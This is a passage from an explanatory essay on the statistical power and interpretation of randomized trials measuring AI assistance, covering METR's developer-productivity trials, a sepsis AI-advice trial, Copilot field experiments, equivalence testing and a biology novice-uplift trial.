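To apply the randomization test described earlier to METR's trial, a researcher could flip the coins again thousands of times on a computer and count how often the gap between the two conditions was at least as large as the real one. This test is valid no matter how similar a developer's times are to each other. METR's trial has an enormous number of alternative assignments with known results, compared with only one in the robot trial.

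The usual remedy for related observations is a clustered standard error, which allows outcomes within a group to be correlated. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argued that whether a study needs one depends on its design. One reason to cluster is that assignment was correlated within groups, which was not the case here. The other reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that researchers sampled groups from a larger population.

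Becker and colleagues note in a footnote that they didn't sample developers at random, so the theory does not necessarily call for clustering, but they accept that clustering would be appropriate for anyone willing to treat the developers as a random sample. Robinson (2020) similarly recommends clustering in experiments when the sampling was by group and the aim is to draw conclusions about groups outside the data. Most people who cite the trial want to draw conclusions about other developers. If AI helps some developers and hinders others, a different sixteen would have had a different average effect, and a standard error that treats tasks as independent doesn't fully allow for that. The published interval seems right for the effect on these sixteen people, but it is probably too narrow for experienced open-source developers in general.

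### Clustering with few developers

Becker and colleagues clustered standard errors by developer, with and without a correction for bias, and got results similar to the main ones. They also used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. It drew developers first and then tasks within each developer, and gave somewhat wider intervals. An interval 13 percent wider than the published one would include zero.

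However, clustered standard errors are unreliable with so few developers. The method adds up each developer's residuals, weighted by the treatment, and estimates the uncertainty from the variation among these sixteen totals. A standard deviation estimated from sixteen numbers is typically off by about 18 percent in either direction. Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small in small samples, because a regression fits the data it was estimated from more closely than it would fit new data.

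Uneven groups make this worse. One developer completed 28 tasks and another only two, and the five busiest did 46 percent of the total, so the trial has effectively fewer than sixteen groups. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tested methods on simulated data with 50 groups of very unequal size. When the largest group always received the treatment, some bootstrap methods produced far too many false positives. Methods based on the jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with one group left out at a time, did much better. Those simulations assigned whole groups to treatment, which is a harder case than METR's, but they also had about three times as many groups.

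With sixteen groups, analysts commonly raise the threshold for significance from 1.96 to 2.13 standard errors. If the standard error stayed at 0.079, the interval would then range from a 0.6 to a 41 percent slowdown, and the p-value would be about 0.04. A standard error 4 percent larger would make the slowdown nonsignificant. The clustered standard error could easily be off by more than that, so we can't use clustering to determine whether the slowdown is significant. The conclusion about the forecasts is much safer, because even if the true standard error were 50 percent larger, the estimate would still be 3.8 standard errors from the developers' prediction.

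A cruder check counts each developer once. According to Becker and colleagues, AI slowed 75 percent of the developers, or 12 of the 16. If each developer had been equally likely to speed up or slow down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time. This result is in the same direction as the main analysis but is not conclusive. The check has little power because it ignores the size of each developer's slowdown.

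### Recht's criticism

In *Are developers finally out of a job*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) called the error bars "made up". He objected to calling the study a randomized controlled trial because every developer worked under both conditions and there was no separate control group. He also questioned the regression's assumptions that AI changes everyone's time by the same factor and that the errors are independent. He would have been content with the mean and standard deviation of the times in each condition.

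These objections seem too strong. Randomizing tasks is as legitimate as randomizing people. Because the assignment was random, β is still a reasonable estimate of the average effect even if AI helps some people more than others, and a randomization test doesn't require independent errors. Recht's preferred summary would also discard the forecasts, which help correct for the harder tasks that happened to be assigned to the AI condition.

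His point about the order of tasks is more serious. Developers chose the order after they knew which tasks allowed AI. If they did the unaided tasks while fresh and left the AI-allowed ones for the evening, the AI-allowed tasks would take longer even if AI had no effect on productivity. More generally, the analysis assumes that the time a task takes depends only on its own assignment, not on what the developer did before it. Random assignment can't guarantee this, because developers choose the order after tasks are assigned.

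Becker and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out developers ordering tasks this way, though none reported doing so. Tiredness probably can't explain the whole slowdown. If tasks take 40 percent longer when a developer is tired, developers would have to be tired for something like 76 percent of AI-allowed tasks and 24 percent of unaided ones for tiredness alone to produce a 19 percent gap. But tiredness could easily account for the statistical significance. The result would no longer be significant if the estimate were two percentage points lower, and it would fall that much if developers were tired for six percentage points more of the AI-allowed tasks than of the unaided ones.

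### Robustness checks and reanalysis

Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways to see whether the slowdown depended on a particular choice.

| Version of the analysis | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19% |
| Without 25 early tasks that METR randomized differently | 20% |
| Only developers who left none of their tasks unfinished by accident | 21% |
| Only developers who finished all their unaided tasks | 42% |
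| Only developers with similar code editors in both conditions | 24% |
| Length of screen recordings instead of reported time | 25% |
| Two extreme assumptions about missing review times | 14% and 23% |

Every version gives a slowdown, so the result probably doesn't come from a quirk of the regression or from developers misreporting their hours. For the tasks with usable recordings, reported times gave almost the same slowdown as the recordings, 24 percent. But all the versions use the same developers and largely the same tasks, so if the coin flips happened to favor unaided work in a way the forecasts missed, every version would share the error. The 14 percent figure would also not be significant if its standard error were 0.079.

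Recht had asked METR to release the data, which are now public. *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025) presents them as an exercise for statistics students and suggests a hierarchical model. Such a model accounts for each developer completing many tasks by estimating the average effect and the variation between developers together.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* examines the broader question of what similar trials would find with different participants, tasks and methods. It starts from METR's summary result, an effect of 0.174 with a standard error of about 0.08, and adds variation between studies. One trial can't show how much studies vary, so the author used estimates from collections of medical and economic trials and also tried a deliberately vague assumption. The estimated probability that the average effect across such studies is a slowdown was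 66 to 79 percent. That is far below the near certainty that many readers might infer from a p-value of 0.03, but it depends heavily on whether medical and economic trials are a good guide to AI trials.

### Carryover, overlap and unfinished tasks

Randomizing the task order as well is a fairly simple remedy for order effects. METR let developers choose the order because it wanted to observe their normal work. A trial that set the order would give a cleaner comparison, but participants would be working in a less natural way.

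Carryover is a harder problem, because only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, and many might have become faster with it during the trial. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they excluded up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks of each developer, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They warned that the trial was too small to draw firm conclusions from such subsets. These checks also can't detect benefits that spill over into unaided work. If a developer discovers a useful function with AI on Monday and uses it unaided on Tuesday, work speeds up in both conditions, and the trial's estimate includes only part of the gain from AI.

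The design also needs tasks with a definite beginning and end. METR's developers sometimes worked on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to measure how long each took. This was probably a minor problem in early 2025, when developers spent only about 4 percent of their time on AI-allowed tasks waiting for AI output. The problem grew as agents took on longer jobs. METR (2026) reported that some participants in its second study had trouble tracking their time because they did unrelated work while an agent ran.

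Long task lists also let participants skip tasks after learning whether they can use AI on them. METR's developers accidentally left 13 assigned tasks unfinished, seven unaided and six with AI allowed, and deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task was too hard. These 37 tasks were about 13 percent of all tasks completed or dropped. If developers gave up on hard tasks more readily when they couldn't use AI, the remaining unaided tasks would be easier and AI would look worse. Becker and colleagues reviewed the deliberately dropped tasks, asked the developers about them, and found no connection with AI access.

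METR originally planned to use block randomization, which sorts tasks into small groups and splits each group evenly between the conditions. It dropped the plan after 25 tasks because the developers' lists were too short, and flipped coins instead. As a result, one developer had nine AI-allowed tasks and two unaided ones, and another had twelve and five. In an analysis that compares each developer only with themselves, an even split would have provided only about 6 percent more information, equivalent to about 15 more tasks.

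### Randomizing developers instead

Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole trial would avoid most of these problems. Nothing could carry over from one condition to the other, and overlapping tasks would matter less, because researchers could measure a developer's total output over several weeks. METR considered this design for future studies but noted that it has lower power.

The loss of power depends on how alike one developer's tasks are after adjusting for the forecasts. Suppose the intraclass correlation of the residuals is 0.1 and each developer does 15 tasks. The design effect is then 2.4, calculated as for teams, and there are only eight developers per arm. The minimum detectable effect rises from a saving of 20 percent to one of 31 percent, or from a slowdown of 25 percent to one of 45 percent. The true loss might be smaller, since differences between METR's developers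 explained little once the regression included the forecasts. With a correlation of 0.1, METR would need about 41 developers instead of 16 to regain its original power.

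## Differences between tasks and between experts

A within-person design compares each expert with themselves, so it doesn't matter that some experts work faster than others, but it still matters if AI helps some more than others. Suppose one lawyer needs 40 minutes to review a contract unaided and another needs 80. If an AI assistant saves each of them a quarter of their time, the uplift is the same for both. If it instead halves one lawyer's time and slows the other down, the average effect depends on which lawyers the researchers recruited. Statisticians call this real variation in uplift "effect heterogeneity", and it can occur between tasks as well as between people.

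### A floor under the standard error

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give each participant an intercept, which is their average performance, and a slope, which is the difference the treatment makes to them. A within-person design removes only the variation in intercepts. Write τ for the standard deviation of the log time ratio across experts and J for the number of experts. Each expert does m tasks, half of them with AI, and σ is the noise in the log time of a single task. For experts in general,

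standard error = √(τ²/J + 4σ²/(J × m))

Adding tasks shrinks only the part that contains m. However many tasks each expert does, the standard error can't fall below τ/√J.

The standard error of METR's 2025 trial with 16 developers, 0.079, includes almost none of this variation between experts. Suppose τ, the standard deviation of the effect across developers, was 0.2. With an average slowdown of 19 percent, about two thirds of developers would then fall between a 3 percent speedup and a 45 percent slowdown. This variation alone would give a standard error of 0.2/√16, or 0.05. If the two sources of error are independent, their squares add, so the total standard error would be √(0.079² + 0.05²), or about 0.09.

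| | For these 16 developers | For similar developers in general, if τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.079 | 0.094 |
| Distance of the estimate from zero | 2.2 standard errors, p ≈ 0.03 | 1.9 standard errors, p ≈ 0.06 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 2% to 39% slower | 1% faster to 43% slower |
| Minimum detectable effect | 20% less time or 25% more | 23% less time or 30% more |

Having only sixteen developers limits precision, and this matters more for small effects. Detecting a 10 percent saving among these sixteen people would take about 1,070 tasks. Detecting the same saving for developers in general would require more people, because power would never get much above 50 percent however many tasks the sixteen completed. Researchers would need at least 29 developers with unlimited tasks, or about 100 developers with 15 tasks each.

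| Experts | Tasks each | Total tasks | Smallest saving the trial can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 240 | 23% |
| 16 | 60 | 960 | 16% |
| 16 | unlimited | unlimited | 13% |
| 64 | 15 | 960 | 12% |
| 240 | 4 | 960 | 11% |

*Assumes τ = 0.2 and the same task noise as in METR's trial, σ = 0.62.*

Psychologists have long made this choice differently. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* (2018) reports that social psychologists typically test many people on a few trials each, while researchers in psychophysics, the study of perception, test a few people on a great many. The paper concludes that adding people gives the most power. In the table, though, most of the benefit comes from going from 16 experts to 64, and going from 64 to 240 adds very little.

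The weakness of this analysis is that small trials can hardly measure τ. Becker and colleagues estimated that AI slowed 12 of their 16 developers, but this split is weak evidence that the effect varied. If AI had slowed every developer by exactly 19 percent, noise alone would have made about five of them look faster with AI. With 15 tasks per developer, the estimated effect for each developer has a standard error of about 0.32, which is larger than any plausible τ. The trial's results are therefore compatible with anything from no heterogeneity to quite a lot.

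### Tasks are a sample too

Researchers usually want to know how AI affects contract review in general, not just the contracts in a trial, and AI may shorten some reviews a lot and others not at all. If the effect has standard deviation ω across tasks and everyone works on the same K different tasks, the standard error of the estimated average effect on tasks of that kind can't fall below ω/√K, however many people take part.

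METR's 246 tasks were all different, so this floor was negligible. The PowerGPT trial gave everyone the same eight problems. If ω were 0.3, the floor would be 0.3/√8, or 0.11, and even with unlimited participants the trial could reliably detect only a saving of at least 26 percent. It found a saving of 58 percent, which is far above that. A smaller saving on eight problems would be hard to generalize to other problems.

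Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, worked out the consequences for experiments in which people respond to a shared set of stimuli, such as words or photographs. Power typically doesn't approach 100 percent as the number of participants grows. It approaches a maximum that depends on the stimuli and may be small. Judd and colleagues illustrated this with a medium-sized effect, d = 0.5, in a design where each person works under both conditions but each task belongs to only one, as if four contracts always came with AI and four others never did. Their formula gives these ceilings:

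| Different tasks | Share of variance due to tasks | Highest power, with unlimited participants |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30% | about 20% |
| 8 | 10% | about 45% |
| 32 | 30% | about 70% |
| 32 | 10% | about 99% |

The ceiling is higher if some people do each task with AI and others do it without, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out and only differences in the effect of AI remain.

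Adding participants may not give a study adequate power if it has too few stimuli, though many researchers choose their samples as if it will. Judd and colleagues cite a research area where the average study had 80 participants and only 12 stimuli. They recommend enlarging whichever sample is smaller, unless the other one varies much more. Choosing very similar tasks also raises power, but the conclusions then apply only to tasks of that type. Ignoring the variation between stimuli is worse because it produces too many false positives, which Judd and colleagues suspect are behind many failed replications in psychology.

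Giving participants different tasks lets a trial cover more of them without adding work for each person. If 30 participants do 15 tasks each, the trial covers 15 tasks when they all share a set and 450 when each has their own. If 450 tasks aren't available, three groups of ten could each have their own 15, for a total of 45. The drawback of individual sets in AI trials is that each task is timed either with AI or without it, never both, because nobody can usefully review the same contract twice. Differences in difficulty then add noise, which forecasts like those in METR's trial can only partly remove.

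### A trial with 228 doctors and six cases

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran a trial to test whether AI advice helps critical care physicians treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians read descriptions of real patients and chose a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Five specialists had rated every possible choice in advance, and the main outcome was how often a physician picked a top-rated one.

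The study randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. Each physician saw four cases drawn at random from a set of six and could go on to the other two. They decided one case unaided and had AI advice on the rest.

Sivaraman and colleagues planned for 250 physicians, which they calculated would give more than 80 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 1.8 in at least one arm, with intraclass correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. An odds ratio compares the odds of a good decision in two groups, where the odds are the probability of a good decision divided by the probability of a bad one. Unaided physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47 percent of the time, so an odds ratio of 1.8 would raise that to 62 percent, an improvement of about 15 percentage points.

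The correlations matter because each physician got the same kind of advice throughout. With about 83 physicians per arm and at least three advised decisions each, an arm has about 250 decisions. These are equivalent to about 208 independent decisions if the correlation is 0.1, but only 139 if it is 0.4.

The study was completed by 228 physicians. Those given a single recommendation made top-rated choices 56 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for those told what to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002). The comparison with unaided decisions, which measures uplift, was less clear. The single recommendation had an odds ratio of 1.69 (interval 1.10 to 2.58, p = 0.077). The interval excludes 1, which would mean no effect, but only the p-value is adjusted for comparing several pairs of groups. The width of the interval implies a minimum detectable odds ratio of about 1.84, close to the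 planned value. Adjusting for the multiple comparisons raises it to about 2.1.

With only six cases, the bigger worry is whether the result extends to other patients. The analysis included random effects for cases and physicians, which allow for some cases being harder than others but not for the advice helping more in some cases than in others, as it very probably did. The AI's recommendation was good for some of these patients and poor for others, and physicians who always followed it would have made a top-rated choice only 32 percent of the time. If the logarithm of the odds ratio varied between cases with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error for complex sepsis cases in general could not fall below 0.5/√6, or 0.20, however many physicians took part. That is about as large as the trial's whole standard error, and it means that a trial with six cases could reliably detect only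 an odds ratio of about 1.8 or more.

Sivaraman and colleagues chose complex cases because they expected the effect in simple ones to be modest or negligible, and detectable only with an extremely large sample. That seems a sensible use of scarce specialists, but it leaves open what the advice would do for an ordinary patient.

### Comparing novices with experts

People often want to know who benefits most from AI as well as the average effect. If AI saves novices 25 minutes and experts 15, the average saving is 20 minutes and the difference between the groups is 10. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and it is much harder to estimate than the average.

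The difference in effect between two equal subgroups has twice the standard error of the average effect, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). In a trial with N people in two equal arms, the average effect has a standard error of 2σ/√N. Each subgroup contains half the people, so the standard error of its effect is √2 times larger. Subtracting one subgroup's estimate from the other multiplies the error by √2 again, which gives 4σ/√N.

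The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times the sample. Detecting one half as large takes sixteen times the sample. The two rules of thumb are based on the same standard error and differ only in the assumed size of the interaction.

| Novices save | Experts save | Average effect | Interaction | Sample needed for the interaction | Power if the average has 80% |
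|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 | 10 | 16 times as large | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 | 20 | 4 times as large | 29% |
| 40 minutes | 0 minutes | 20 | 40 | the same | 80% |

Data Colada uses a different baseline and gets larger numbers. Suppose a first study tests only novices and finds an effect, and a second adds experts to see whether the effect disappears. The second study needs twice as many people in each of its four groups, so four times as many in total as the first. If the effect is 70 percent smaller among experts instead of absent, and the first study had 100 people, the second needs 800.

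Gelman regards an interaction half the size of the main effect as a reasonable default rather than a fixed rule. With AI, interactions may sometimes be larger, and so easier to detect, since a tool could plausibly speed novices up and slow experts down. But in a trial that recruits only experienced people, the subgroups are fairly alike, so small interactions seem more likely.

Data Colada points out that people often mistakenly conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) come close to this mistake in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. They report that GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, significantly raised output for newer and more junior developers at Microsoft but not for longer-serving and more senior ones. The estimated gains were 39 percent for newer staff and 13 percent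 for longer-serving staff, and 40 percent for juniors and 7 percent for seniors. Neither gap was significant (p = 0.21 and 0.13), as the researchers acknowledge. With 1,746 developers, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 60 percentage points or more. The pattern may well be real, since it fits earlier studies in which AI helped less skilled workers more, but this experiment adds little evidence for it.

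METR's first trial had much less power to detect differences between kinds of task. If its 246 tasks had been split evenly into two kinds, the standard error of the difference in AI's effect would have been about 0.16. The trial could have reliably detected a difference only if it was at least as large as AI adding 25 percent to the time for one kind of task and taking 20 percent off the other. Becker and colleagues found a larger slowdown on tasks that developers knew well, and they called the evidence moderate. They had asked about familiarity for only the later half of the tasks, which makes the comparison even less precise. They examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, several by comparing subsets like these.

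One of those subsets is the only developer with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor, the AI code editor. This developer was faster with AI, which might mean that the slowdown disappears with practice, but one person can't establish that. If this developer did 15 tasks, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.32, and only a saving of about 59 percent or more would be reliably detectable. More tasks would show whether AI helped this developer, but not whether experience was the reason. As with the two robot teams, a group of one gives no information about how much its members vary. Becker and colleagues also noted that heavy users' unaided skills may fade, which would make AI look better by slowing their work without it. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed about as much as the rest.

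Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that trials have enough power to account for heterogeneity and specify whether they concern novices or experts. They also propose a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, which would require about 70 percent more participants for any given effect. A trial with a few dozen experts is unlikely to meet both standards.

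### The reanalysis of METR's later data

METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer AI tools and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR estimated that AI reduced task times by 18 percent for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4 percent reduction, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. The 14-point gap between the two estimates is only about one standard error.

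METR considered these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had kept themselves or some of their tasks out of the study when they didn't want to work without AI. How much this matters depends on how much AI's effect varies. If AI helped equally with everything, the missing tasks would not change the average. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) therefore used the public data to look for variation in the effect.

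| Estimate by TFD | Time saved with AI |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 6% |
| Tasks on which developers expected AI to save at least an hour | 12% |
| All other tasks | 5% |
| Developer with the largest estimated saving | 25% |

TFD gave no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation from METR's gives a standard error of about 0.06 for the overall effect. The interval for the 6 percent saving therefore runs from roughly a 16 percent saving to a 5 percent slowdown. The difference between 12 and 5 percent has a standard error of at least 0.12, so it is well under one standard error from zero. Detecting a true difference of that size would take at least 14,000 tasks. TFD had also tried several cutoffs before settling on 60 minutes, partly because higher ones gave larger differences. Still, the direction of the difference agrees with the first trial, where Becker and colleagues found no slowdown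 on the tasks that developers expected to gain most from AI.

The figure of 25 percent comes from partial pooling. With about 14 tasks per developer, individual estimates are so noisy that the most extreme one is mostly luck. If AI saved every developer exactly 7 percent and the noise were the same as in METR's first trial, the luckiest of 57 would still appear to save more than half their time. A model with partial pooling pulls each developer's estimate toward the group average:

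pooled estimate = group average + w × (developer's own estimate − group average), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the developer's own estimate. If τ is 0.2 and s is 0.33, w is about 0.27, so the pooled estimate keeps roughly a quarter of the developer's distance from the average. A developer whose own tasks suggest a 50 percent saving gets a pooled estimate of about 21 percent. Developers with more tasks have a smaller s, so their pooled estimates stay closer to their own results. The model estimates τ from the same data, and when there is no sign of heterogeneity, every developer's pooled estimate is the average.

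TFD's model put the average saving at 7 percent and the largest developer's saving at 25 percent. In a group of 57, the largest value usually lies about 2.3 standard deviations from the average. This suggests that the model's own τ was close to 0.2, if the developers did similar numbers of tasks. The top developer's true effect would then have a 95 percent range from about a 46 percent saving to a 5 percent slowdown, and wider if τ is wrong. Pooled estimates vary less than the true effects do, so with τ at 0.2, somebody among the 57 probably saved about 40 percent, but the data can't be used to identify that person.

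TFD then estimated that the average saving would be about 20 percent if half of the tasks and developers were missing and that half resembled those with the largest savings. TFD chose inputs that lean high and did not offer this figure as a best guess. The estimate suggests that, with plausible differences between tasks and between developers, the real effect could be substantial even if the measured effect is small.

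### Why thousands of developers can be too few

Cui and colleagues studied Copilot in experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at three companies and still reported problems with statistical power. They measured output in pull requests, which are finished pieces of code submitted for review. Most developers submit none in a typical week, and a few submit many. Before the experiments began, the standard deviation of pull requests was well above the mean at every company.

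| Company | Developers | Pull requests per week, mean (standard deviation) | Weeks with at least one | Standard error of the effect | Smallest detectable increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | 0.86 (1.49) | 37% | 13 points | 36% |
| Accenture | 320 | 0.13 (0.47) | 13% | 19 points | 52% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,054 | 0.73 (1.23) | 34% | 43 points | 119% |

*The last column is 2.8 times the standard error. The means and standard deviations are those of the control groups.*

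The largest experiment, at the manufacturer, was the least precise. The company gave everyone access within about six weeks and varied only the date, so its two groups differed in access only briefly. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails later raised this to more than 40 percent, but the control group gained access soon afterward.

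Some of the variation in output comes from measuring ordinary work. Developers also attend meetings, plan and review other people's code, and senior managers may write hardly any code. The time to finish a defined task varies much less. Detecting a 25 percent rise in output would take about 770 developers in each arm, assuming one week of pull requests per person and the spread seen at Microsoft. The same gain in speed cuts the time for a task by 20 percent. Detecting that would take about 125 developers in each arm, assuming one task per person and the noise in METR's first trial.

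## What a result of no significant difference rules out

A trial with low power will often find no significant difference even if AI makes one. Suppose the sixteen lawyers from the earlier example review their contracts, and the eight with an AI assistant finish 5 minutes sooner on average. With a standard error of 10 minutes, this difference is far from significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 26 minutes saved to 16 minutes lost, on a job that normally takes an hour, so the law firm can't conclude that the assistant doesn't save time.

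A 95% confidence interval contains the effects that are compatible with the data, meaning that testing any of them as the true effect would give a p-value above 0.05. The interval for the lawyers includes zero, which is all that "not significant" means. It also includes a saving of 25 minutes, which most firms would pay a lot for.

Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim on a nonsignificant result.

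### Testing for equivalence

No trial can show that an effect is exactly zero, because some tiny effect would always fit the data about as well. But if researchers decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter, they can use an equivalence test to test whether the effect is smaller than that margin.

Suppose the law firm decides beforehand that a difference of less than 10 minutes in either direction is unimportant. The usual test for equivalence consists of two one-sided tests, one against each end of that range, and both must succeed. To rule out a saving of 10 minutes or more, the estimated saving must be at least 1.76 standard errors below 10 minutes. The observed saving of 5 minutes is only half a standard error below it. To rule out a slowdown of 10 minutes or more, the estimate must be at least 1.76 standard errors above the other end of the range, and it is only 1.5 above.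 Both tests fail, so the firm can't call the two groups equivalent.

A 90 percent confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. Each test allows a 5 percent risk of error on one side, so the matching interval leaves out 5 percent at each end. The groups count as equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margins. For the lawyers, the interval runs from 13 minutes lost to 23 minutes saved. This is wider than the 20-minute range between the margins, so it could not have fitted inside them whatever the estimate had been.

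As Lakens points out, the results of an equivalence test and an ordinary significance test can occur in any combination. A trial with thousands of lawyers might find a two-minute saving that is significantly different from zero but too small to matter. The trial with sixteen lawyers shows neither a significant difference nor equivalence, so it is inconclusive.

Choosing the margin is the hard part. Medicine sometimes has a natural one. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100-millimeter back pain scale, on which patients say they feel slightly better, rather than the same, after an improvement of 9 millimeters. Where no natural margin exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to study, which with 100 people per group is about d = 0.41. This is better than no margin, but it makes the margin depend on the budget. With eight lawyers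 per arm, the margin would be about d = 1.55, or 31 minutes, which nobody would call unimportant.

If the true effect is zero, the number of people per arm needed for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / d² ≈ 17/d²

where d is now the margin. The 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test. The 1.282 takes the place of the 0.84 in the earlier formula because the estimate can now stray too far in either direction, so the 20 percent risk of failure splits into 10 percent on each side. Lakens gives exact figures:

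| Effects to rule out | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| Above d = 0.8 | 28 | 35 |
| Above d = 0.5 | 70 | 88 |
| Above d = 0.2 | 429 | 542 |
| Above d = 0.1 | 1,713 | 2,165 |

Ruling out an effect takes slightly more people than detecting one of the same size. Detecting an effect of d = 0.5, for example, takes 64 people per arm. The table assumes that the true effect is exactly zero, and a trial needs more people if it isn't. If the true effect of AI is d = 0.1, showing that it is below 0.2 takes about 1,240 people per arm instead of 429.

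When only one direction matters, a single one-sided test is enough. For example, a regulator who worries that AI makes a dangerous task easier doesn't need to rule out that AI makes it harder. The test needs about 50 people per arm for a margin of d = 0.5 and about 310 for d = 0.2.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

That worry prompted one of the largest trials of AI assistance in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work that someone could misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

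The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two arms. The 77 people in one arm had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the 76 in the other had internet access alone. Everyone worked independently on five tasks. The primary outcome was whether a person completed all three tasks that the researchers considered the core of the workflow. The staff who judged the results didn't know which arm each result came from.

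| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, one of the core tasks | 68.8% (53 people) | 55.3% (42 people) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |

On the primary outcome, the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people in the AI arm had succeeded, the estimate would have favored AI. Active Site warned in its own summary that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

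The cell culture result narrowly missed significance, but the interval for the difference runs from 2 percentage points in favor of the internet to 28 in favor of AI, so a substantial benefit is more plausible than none. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant (79.7 against 62.5 percent, P = 0.025). That comparison deserves some caution because AI access could have influenced who kept attending, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

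### Why a rare outcome wastes a sample

The trial had 153 participants, a fairly large sample for most purposes, but only nine of them succeeded. When success is rare, the precision of the ratio between the arms' success rates depends mainly on the number of successes, so the 144 people who failed added very little precision.

The table shows what a trial of this size could have detected at different rates of unaided success.

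| Success without AI | Smallest rate with AI the trial could reliably detect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6%, as observed for all three core tasks | 22% | 3.4 |
| 18.8%, as the researchers had expected | 39% | 2.1 |
| 55.3%, as observed for cell culture | 77% | 1.4 |

*Calculated for 76 or 77 people per arm, with a two-sided 5 percent test and 80 percent power.*

So AI would have had to more than triple the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for an effect that was much easier to detect. Based on pilot simulations, they expected 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, which would have given them 90 percent power with about 75 people per arm and a one-sided test. Their estimate of the control group's success at cell culture was nearly right, but they expected 59 and 42 percent of the group to succeed at the other two core tasks,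 and only 18 and 12 percent did. Using the actual success rate, they later calculated that the trial had about 36 percent power if AI doubled the odds of success and 73 percent if it tripled them. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent would take about 320 people per arm.

A yes-or-no outcome also discards information about how far people got. Suppose that progress follows a bell curve and the researchers record only whether each person passed a cutoff. For small effects, the share of the information that survives is

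φ² / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of people who pass and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff. If half of them pass, 64 percent survives. If 6.6 percent pass, only 27 percent does, and 153 people provide about as much information as 41 people with a graded score.

Power describes what a trial was likely to find before it began. Once the results are in, the interval is a better guide to what they rule out. The difference in this trial was −1.4 percentage points, with a fairly narrow interval from −9.9 to 6.9. That rules out the 21.6-point gain that its designers had planned for, at least for novices using these models in these conditions. It doesn't rule out a doubling of the rate, because the rate was so low that doubling it would add less than 7 points. Whether the point difference or the ratio matters more depends on the question, but the ratio seems more relevant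 if the concern is how many more people could do something dangerous.

### What the finer measures recovered

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI arm had more people at 21 of the 22 steps. That count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the steps are far from independent. A regression on the furthest step reached, which allows for this, gave a probability of between 81 and 96 percent that AI helped, depending on the task. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (P = 0.02).

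These probabilities come from Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior, a distribution describing which effects are plausible before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior. If the model and the prior are right, the posterior's 95 percent credible interval contains the true effect with 95 percent probability.

A second Bayesian model combined success and failure on all five tasks, using partial pooling and allowing for differences in participants' skill. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was about 86 percent. Very large effects are therefore unlikely, and a modest benefit is more likely than not.

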